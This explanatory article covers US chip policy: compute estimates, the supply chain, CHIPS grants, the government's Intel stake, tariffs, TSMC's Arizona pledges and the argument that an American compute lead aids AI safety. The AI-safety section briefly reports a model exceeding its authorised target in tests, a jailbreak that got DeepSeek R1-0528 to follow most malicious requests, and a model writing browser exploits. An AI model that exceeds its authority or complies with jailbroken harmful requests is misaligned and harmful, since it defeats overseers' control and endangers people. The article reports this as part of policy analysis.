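# US semiconductor policy and AI safety: how government and chipmakers coordinate on AI hardware, and what follows for frontier AI

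## AI chips: what they do, who makes them and who regulates them

US semiconductor policy is the body of laws, subsidies, trade rules and ownership stakes through which the American government influences who makes computer chips, where they make them and whom they may sell them to. Since 2022 much of this policy has concerned AI chips, which are processors for the calculations used in artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Building a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, requires a great many of these chips, and only a handful of firms in a few countries know how to make them. American officials therefore treat the supply as a matter of national power. Researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether the policy reduces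 those dangers or adds to them.

### Compute, training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a recipe for combining them with whatever a user types in. Training sets those numbers over weeks or months. Computers repeatedly run text, images or problems through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these at the same time. This computing power is usually called "compute". Engineers count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

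As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, which some AI laws use as a threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

To turn 10^26 operations into chips, take a chip that does 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. No training run keeps its chips busy all the time, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and

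10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. It would take one chip nearly 8,000 years, or about 32,000 chips 90 days.

The largest runs are now well past that size. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate on record, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That estimate comes from a December 2026 note by Our World in Data, which uses figures from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. A run of that size would take about 300,000 of the chips in the worked example running for 90 days. Newer chips are several times faster, so the real number was probably lower. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, so the growth was about fifty-million-fold in eight years.

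These estimates are rough. Where a developer publishes enough about a model and its data, Epoch AI counts the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, or, if that information is missing, it may infer the compute from the model's test scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the 90% range is a factor of three either way for the best-documented models and a factor of 31 for speculative ones. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so another model may already hold the record. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for what is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

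The trend is more certain than any single figure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have bought more and faster chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training.

They pay for all this because more compute has tended to give better models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting the next token falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and small falls in error have gone together with large gains in what models can do. Nobody has fully explained this relation, and it holds only if the rest of the training method is good. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier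 model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that more compute helps, since according to OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra* it led the field at release in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. But OpenAI changed its methods along with its compute, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

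Developers also use compute to test training recipes before they commit to an expensive run, and to serve customers afterwards. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The run in the worked example would occupy about 0.2% of the stock, and a run of GPT-6 Astra's size about 2%. Most of the world's AI chips are therefore doing something other than training a record-breaking model at any moment, which complicates any attempt to govern AI by monitoring or withholding chips.

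### From design to data centre

Most companies that sell AI chips do not make them. Nvidia, based in California, designs its GPUs and has other companies manufacture them. Its chips provided more than half of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026. AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips, and Google designs its TPUs with the American firm Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

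The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other firms. The foundry builds up billions of transistors on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The largest foundry company is TSMC of Taiwan, which took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea took 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, took 5.4%. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts a 44% share for TSMC in 2026, but of a wider market that includes companies making chips of their own design. The higher figure is the better guide for AI, and if anything it is too low, because it covers cheap chips for televisions and cars, while TSMC makes nearly all the AI processors that American firms design.

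Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers indicating denser, more efficient circuits. Processes of 7nm and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. TSMC faces slightly more competition in the most advanced processes than market shares suggest. Intel and Samsung both had 2nm products on sale in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were a laptop processor and a phone chip, though, and neither firm has yet drawn much AI business away from Taiwan.

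A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with thousands of connections to the processor. Two South Korean companies supply more than four-fifths of HBM. SK hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reported in October in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

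Memory has become scarce, too. Revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, almost entirely because prices rose. Most of the large new factories will not open until 2028, according to Counterpoint figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

Foundries and memory makers in turn depend on lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines, as *From Washington to Veldhoven*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing each layer several times, at greater cost. SMIC does this, and according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography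 Loophole*, it is developing a 5nm process that could let Huawei make near-frontier AI chips at scale. The United States and its partners also control many lesser-known specialised inputs, as Lin observes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. American firms, for instance, sell most of the software for chip design and much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip.

Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC leads here as well, with a method it calls CoWoS, and has raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng's forecast for the market research firm IDC. SemiMedia reports that two other Taiwanese companies, ASE and SPIL, take the orders that TSMC cannot fill. A packaging shortage is as bad for the customer as a processor shortage, because a processor without its memory cannot run a large model.

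The packaged chips then go into servers, and the servers into racks with cooling and fast network links. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the assembly. They compete with one another and with American brands such as Dell, so controlling this step gives a government less leverage than controlling foundries or lithography machines.

Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google had the most, thanks to its own TPUs. Several of these companies rent out their chips as cloud providers, so a chip's owner and its user are often different firms. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced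 developers together probably used less than half.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States thus holds most of the chips but depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to make them. In an October issue of the same newsletter, Stewart (2026) summarises research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the supply chain.

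### The American authorities and their instruments

Congress passes the laws and approves the funding. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds chip factories and research. Congressional committees can also summon chip executives and demand documents from their companies.

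The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It publishes a list of controlled goods with technical descriptions, and for AI chips the main test is computing performance. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most American exports don't need one. A licence permits a particular transaction, and the exporter must state what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose. BIS reviews the application with officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and they may approve it, attach conditions or refuse it. BIS often announces in advance how it will decide, such as with a "presumption of denial", which means a refusal is likely, or "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open.

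The Entity List restricts exports to specific companies, institutes and individuals that a committee of several US government departments considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed firm goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, often even for goods that unlisted firms can buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. A listing does not ban all trade with a firm, and it does not by itself stop the firm from buying goods that US rules don't cover.

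Under the "foreign direct product" rules, BIS can require a licence for certain goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. Since practically every advanced foundry uses American tools, BIS can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers. The Dutch government has its own licensing system for ASML's machines, and the US government has relied on persuasion as well as its own rules to influence their export.

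Other offices in the Commerce Department fund the chip industry. The CHIPS Program Office negotiates awards with manufacturers, and a separate CHIPS office funds research. In 2025 the Trump administration put the program office under a new US Investment Accelerator, and the department began to take shares in chip companies as well as subsidise them. The department therefore both finances chip firms and regulates their exports. The president can direct it to loosen or tighten export controls, and also issues executive orders, sets tariffs and bargains with foreign leaders over chips.

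### AI safety

All of these instruments act on chips, factories and companies, and only indirectly on what an AI model does. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. One source of harm is misuse, such as using a capable model to break into computers or develop a weapon. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Another source is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users and, in the worst case, nobody can correct it or shut it down. Mild forms have already appeared in tests. Given difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when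 it ran without the safeguards of the public product. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases, according to OpenAI, although a developer's test of its own model is limited evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Competition among developers can make both misuse and loss of control more likely, because a company or government that fears a rival may shorten its testing, release a model too early or put off work on safeguards.

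## How the US government and chip firms work together

Since 2022 the federal government has tried to move more chip manufacturing from Asia to the United States. The Biden administration paid companies to build American factories. The Trump administration has kept most of those grants, but has also threatened tariffs on companies that build elsewhere and begun to take shares in companies that receive federal money.

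### Grants, tax credits and limits on China

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. A company that wants a factory grant applies to the Commerce Department and negotiates a contract, which divides the project into milestones such as finishing a building, installing machines or reaching a certain output. The company pays for the work first, and Commerce pays out the matching part of the grant when the company proves that it has reached a milestone. A company that misses a milestone's due date loses that payment. If it has not finished the project by a later "clawback date", Commerce may demand the earlier payments back.

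*Semiconductors* (2026), an August audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal spending for Congress, describes these rules and the state of the programme. By mid-July 2026, Commerce had awarded $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, plus some loans. Of these projects, 33 involve making chips, and the others mostly produce materials or package and test finished chips. Commerce had paid out only $13.1 billion by April. Excluding Intel, companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the due date, and had 125 still to reach, nine of which were behind the expected schedule. One company delayed two projects by two years so it could open a new site sooner.

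The tax credit is often worth more than the grant. It originally covered 25% of the cost of a qualifying chip factory and its equipment, and Congress raised the rate to 35% from 2026. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion on such a factory gets $3.5 billion back, in cash if it owes less tax than that. TSMC's CHIPS grant was $6.6 billion, about 10% of the more than $65 billion it then expected its factories to cost. Officials choose who gets a grant, whereas any company that meets the rules can claim the credit. The 2022 law offered the credit only for projects begun before the end of 2026.

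The act also limits what recipients may do in China. For ten years after an award, a company may not materially expand its production of advanced chips there, and Commerce's 2023 rules set the limit at 5% of a plant's capacity. For older chips the limit is 10%, and a company may build a new plant for them only if at least 85% of the output goes into products for the Chinese market. Recipients also may not enter joint research or licensing deals with certain Chinese entities on sensitive technology. Commerce can take back the whole grant if a company breaks these rules, and the tax credit has a similar ten-year restriction. The limits matter most to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which already have large plants in China. They do not restrict chip sales to Chinese customers, which fall under export controls.

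### The Intel deal

Intel was the largest recipient of CHIPS money. In November 2024 Commerce agreed to pay it up to $7.865 billion for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel also had an award of about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a project to make chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The company needed the money, having just reported a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion. Its chief financial officer told investors that the grant agreement was "ironclad", according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). In that lawsuit, an Intel shareholder asks a court to cancel the share deal that followed the agreement.

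The agreement became less certain in March 2025, when Trump told Congress that it should get rid of the CHIPS Act and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that he might withhold promised grants. By the end of June, Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million it had already earned.

On August 5 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about the Chinese investments of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Two days later Trump called on Tan to resign. Tan went to the White House on August 11, where Trump later said he had told him that the United States should get 10% of Intel. The board met on August 14, 20 and 22, and the company announced the deal on August 22.

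Under the terms that Intel announced, the government acquired 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, which was below the market price. It paid with grants that it had already promised: what remained of the factory award, and the money for Secure Enclave. The share price is the sum of those two amounts divided by the number of shares:

($5.695 billion + $3.174 billion) ÷ 433.3 million = $20.47.

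Commerce also received a five-year warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a fixed price. It covers about 5% of Intel at $20 a share and takes effect only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Intel received its money sooner and with far fewer conditions. Commerce dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached and stopped asking for progress reports on them. It also gave up its right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or to share in the projects' profits. GAO found that Commerce now treats Intel's six projects as complete once the company has spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the projects counted as complete when the new terms took effect, even though Intel had said a month earlier that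 it was slowing construction in Ohio. By April 2026 Intel had received $7.865 billion, about 60% of what Commerce had paid out under the factory programme.

The government thus gave up Intel's commitment to build factories in exchange for a stake in the company. Only the warrant and the Secure Enclave contract still tie Intel to manufacturing. A letter to Commerce on the Senate Banking Committee's website objected that Intel no longer had to build its planned factories, and that the government, its largest shareholder, would have no voice in how it was run. The limits on expansion in China may still apply, because Congress wrote them into the statute and the new agreement discharges Intel's obligations only "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable Law".

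The public announcement presented the deal as a sign of the administration's confidence in Intel. Board papers unsealed in the shareholder's lawsuit, however, describe a Commerce lawyer warning Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", as Primack (2026) reported in December in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The lawyer added that the president expected to announce a deal on these terms. The papers also record advice to the chief financial officer that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should weigh the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers.

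These are Intel's notes of what its executive heard, and the full minutes remain sealed at the company's request. But someone prepared the notes for the directors while the board was deciding, months before anyone sued, so they are better evidence of pressure than the shareholder's later inferences. They also suggest that the administration offered more than cash. A government that buys chips and regulates their export can help a chipmaker in many ways, and Intel's foundry business badly needed customers.

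The deal's legality is still in dispute. The CHIPS Act provides grants, loans and loan guarantees, and Paisner argues that neither it nor any other law lets Commerce acquire shares in a listed company. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the transaction void. A former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the lawsuit as a check that Congress had failed to provide. In April 2026 Commerce moved the case from a Delaware state court to federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

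The stake has done well as an investment so far. It peaked at $61 billion and was worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026). The administration often cites the gain, but the gain is little indication of how many more chips Intel makes in the United States.

### Shares as the price of new awards

Commerce has since made shares a regular part of its awards. When it sets the size of a factory grant, it now considers how much equity the company will hand over, which it did not do before August 2025. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave Commerce $277 million in shares in return for a grant of the same amount, and warrants in return for a $1.3 billion loan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses the CHIPS offices, issued terms for research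 funding in April that allow Commerce to ask for shares, warrants, patent licences or royalties (NIST, 2026).

Commerce had first promised much of this research money to others, chiefly Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had picked to run a national semiconductor research centre. In August 2025 Commerce declared Natcast's $7.4 billion award void, saying officials had set up the nonprofit unlawfully. It also cancelled or paused awards for packaging research. In all, it cancelled $7.8 billion of awards out of the $11 billion research budget. GAO estimates that the change at the research centre led to the loss of at least two years of planning, and found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements for the centre.

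Commerce then began to fund individual companies. It gave $500 million to SandboxAQ to use AI to search for new chipmaking materials, $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh conditions, and $150 million to xLight for a new light source for EUV lithography. In May 2026, NIST (2026) announced letters of intent with quantum computing firms, and nine such preliminary awards total about $2 billion. All of them involve equity.

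In July Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies for $874 million, this time with a focus on AI computing. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists them:

| Company | Up to | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical data links built in beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of memory for AI |
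| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging that stacks chips and joins them with thousands of wires |
| Extropic | $75 million | Low-energy processors that use random heat fluctuations to compute |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers for chip wiring and packaging |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Base materials for lasers and light detectors |

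Commerce will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each of the seven as a condition of payment. The awards are not final. A letter of intent only starts a further round of checks, and Commerce may still change the amounts or drop a company.

The federal government held stakes in 41 companies by December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Other counts differ, partly because some trackers count deals instead of companies and partly because no agency publishes an official list (Ehsan 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman 2026) counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion as of the end of July, 24 of them made by the Commerce Department. Many of the companies mine minerals or produce energy, and Intel accounts for almost a third of the money. Trump has also talked about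 a stake in Nvidia, which would make the government part-owner of the company whose exports it controls most closely.

### From factories to the wider AI industry

Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the July awards as a change of strategy. Cytera argues that the United States cannot reproduce Taiwan's factories at a reasonable cost, and would do better to support bottleneck technologies around the processor, such as packaging, memory and optical links, and rely on allies for the rest. The awards are small by industry standards, but so are most of the recipients, and public money may attract private investors.

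Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Commerce Department made nine new factory awards, with grants of about $765 million, for rare-earth magnets, metal refining and chips that handle electric power. None was for a factory that makes AI processors. The new research awards and letters of intent come to nearly $3.8 billion, but more than half is for quantum computing, which today's AI doesn't use.

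Factories still dominate the programme as a whole, with $31.7 billion in grants. By July, Commerce had committed 89% of its factory budget, leaving less than $4 billion. A single leading-edge factory costs tens of billions, so the change in direction partly reflects what Commerce could still afford. Cytera also praises the July awards for avoiding permanent state ownership. The ownership may prove temporary, but NIST's announcement makes a government stake a condition of every award and gives no date for selling it.

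With most of the factory money committed, the administration now depends more on the tax credit and on tariffs to get factories built.

### Tariffs and investment pledges

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays when goods enter the country. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to put tariffs on goods if the Commerce Department finds that importing them threatens national security. The department began a Section 232 investigation into chips in April 2025. That August, Trump announced a 100% tariff on chips and promised to exempt companies that were building in the United States.

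The tariff he signed in January 2026 was much narrower. It put 25% on certain advanced AI chips and exempted those bound for American data centres. It mainly affected chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, giving the government a share of the revenue from those sales.

An agreement with Taiwan in the same month lets Taiwanese companies avoid chip tariffs by building factories in the United States. While a company is building an American factory, it may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of the Section 232 duty. After the factory opens, it may import 1.5 times the capacity. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could thus import the chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. The government gets factories without paying for them directly, and the company protects its sales to American customers.

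TSMC has made the largest pledges. It announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in 2020 and had raised the plan to $65 billion by 2024. In March 2025 it added $100 billion. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion for chipmaking and packaging (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026). On December 4, at a groundbreaking in Phoenix with Trump, chief executive C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026). The full site would have twelve plants for making and packaging chips and a research centre (trend.at, *TSMC investiert weitere 100 Milliarden Dollar in den USA*, 2026).

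At the ceremony, Trump credited his tariffs for TSMC's investment. They cannot explain the first $65 billion, which TSMC had committed before he returned to office in 2025, most of it under Biden and with help from the CHIPS Act. The tariffs may explain some of the rest, but demand for AI chips soared over the same period, and ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) links the project's growth to that demand and to worry about relying on Taiwan. TSMC's customers would have wanted more factories somewhere anyway, so the tariffs, the tax credit and political pressure probably influenced where TSMC built them more than whether it did.

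A pledge is also much weaker than a grant contract because it gives Commerce no milestones to check and no payment to withhold, although the government can threaten new tariffs if a company falls behind. The December figure was so new that the latest formal statements from TSMC and NIST still gave $265 billion that evening, as EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) noted. Job estimates also vary, probably because they count different kinds of work. Wei spoke of 18,000 jobs at TSMC itself, while the White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

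### Sites, permits and power

The federal government also helps companies build faster. In October 2024 Congress exempted many CHIPS projects from federal environmental review, which can take years. Commerce's Investment Accelerator helps companies with projects over $1 billion get permits and deal with other agencies.

The government gives similar help to data centres, where most AI chips end up. An executive order of July 2025 speeds up federal permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and for the power plants and lines that serve them. It also opens federal land to these projects. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and power plants. These measures cost the government little and save companies time, which many now value more than a subsidy. They also help chipmakers, because customers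 who cannot get electricity have little reason to buy more chips.

### What American factories make so far

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4nm chips in volume since late 2024. In October 2025 it produced its first wafer for Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. The site also makes chips for Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to ABC News. Intel makes its most advanced laptop processors at its own Arizona plant.

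This is still a small part of world production. TSMC planned its first Arizona factory for 240,000 wafers a year, about 1.5% of the more than 16 million the company can make. The factory's share of advanced wafers is higher, because most wafers carry older kinds of chip, but probably still below 10%. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2024 that the United States would have 28% of world capacity for processors below 10nm by 2032, up from none in 2022. The forecast predates TSMC's last three pledges and may prove too low if TSMC carries them out, or too high if the projects run late.

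Most of the later steps in making AI chips still happen in Asia. TSMC has been sending processors from Arizona to Taiwan to be joined to memory, because its CoWoS packaging lines are there. The memory comes mostly from Asia too. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near TSMC's Arizona site but does not plan to start production until 2028. SK hynix plans to start production at a memory-packaging plant in Indiana at about the same time. Until these plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most finished AI chips, including many whose processors come from Arizona.

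### Conditions, and the absence of AI safety

None of the published criteria for these awards concerns AI safety. GAO lists the criteria Commerce applied to its recent factory grants. The most important is a project's effect on economic and national security. The others cover commercial prospects, finances, technical readiness, the workforce, and either benefits to the community or the need for a subsidy. In these criteria, security means reliable supplies and protection against hackers and spies. In its July announcement, NIST asks for shares and likewise does not mention how anyone will use the resulting AI hardware. OBSIDIA's research on malicious components comes closest to a safety measure, but its purpose is to protect chips from tampering.

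Commerce has added conditions to CHIPS grants that Congress did not spell out. Under Biden it asked companies with large grants to arrange childcare for their workers, a requirement it has since removed from some agreements, and under Trump it has asked for shares. It could try to add safety conditions too, such as requiring a feature that helps verify a chip's location. But most of the money has gone to companies that manufacture other firms' designs or supply materials, and these companies do not decide which features an AI chip has. Nvidia decides this for the chips it designs, but it has received no CHIPS factory grant to which Commerce could attach such a condition.

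## The view that an American lead in chips makes AI safer

Although Commerce attaches no safety conditions to its awards, some people who worry about advanced AI still want a strong American chip industry and strict limits on China's access to chips. They argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, that the country with the most compute will probably build it first, and that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. The government shares some of their reasons but emphasizes safety much less.

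### The government's reasons

The Trump administration set out its reasons in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprints much of the text with its researchers' comments in a document also titled *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration has kept this reasoning since adopting "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI in September 2026. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* repeats the plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem almost word for word, with "security" in place of "military".

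The official documents mix three aims: a chip supply that would survive the loss of Taiwan, economic and military advantage over China, and influence over the rules for AI.

The case for secure supply starts from how few chips the United States makes. The White House's January 2026 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), summarises the Commerce Department's finding that the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. Missiles, radar, power grids, phone networks and pacemakers all contain chips, so a break in imports could weaken both the armed forces and the economy. Commerce recommended that month's narrow tariff, and broader tariffs once trade talks end. Under the agreement with Taiwan, signed the day after the proclamation, Taiwanese companies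 are also to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI capacity, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026).

The 10% figure covers all chips. Dependence on Taiwan is greater for AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them there. If China blockaded the island, American data centres would keep running but would get few new chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the American stock would otherwise have grown at that rate, a year without new chips would leave the country with about 30% (1 ÷ 3.3) of the compute it expected. SMIC could keep making Huawei's chips in the meantime, so the American lead in compute might shrink, though perhaps not by much, because Chinese factories also depend on imports. Factories in Arizona add little to the lead while Taiwan is safe, but they could preserve part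 of it if Taiwan were cut off, provided that the United States can also package the chips and obtain memory.

Officials most often mention economic and military advantage as the aim. The Action Plan calls for tighter export controls because compute supports economic growth and new military capabilities. It proposes checking where advanced chips are located, and placing controls on the components of chipmaking machines as well as complete machines.

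The third aim, influence over the rules, depends on exports. Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, called for the worldwide adoption of American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". The government would help companies sell chips, models and software abroad as a package. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS compares this to how Huawei won mobile network contracts by offering equipment, finance and support together. But Chilukuri also sees a tension between seeking "dominance" and asking allies to depend on American technology, since many of them already worry about relying on American cloud companies.

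The aims can also conflict. Tariffs may bring factories to the United States, but they make data centres more expensive, as Emily Kilcrease of CNAS warned in 2025. The January tariff avoids this problem by exempting chips for American data centres, so it puts little pressure on the companies that buy the most AI chips.

On safety, the Action Plan recommends research into how AI models work and how to control them, and asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. In one passage, the plan says that because American models are ahead, the dangers testers find in them are a preview of what adversaries will have later.

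At other times Trump has treated the lead as a reason for less oversight. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) reports that he called off the signing of an AI order on May 21, 2026, because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licences for AI models.

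### The safety argument

The fullest recent version of the safety argument is in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The argument has four premises.

One argument for this view is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever the United States does. China is the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled developers working near the frontier, and its government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would presumably continue and build it somewhat later.

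This view also holds that compute largely determines who develops the most advanced AI first. Anthropic argues that most past gains in AI came from using more compute, and that talent, data and good algorithms are of little use without enough of it. It cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

The argument also assumes that a democracy would handle the technology better if it led. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do much of this work without them. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared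 with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

Finally, a lead gives the leader time. Close competition tempts companies to cut testing short, and Anthropic adds that it makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Anthropic believes that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and a stronger position in safety talks with China.

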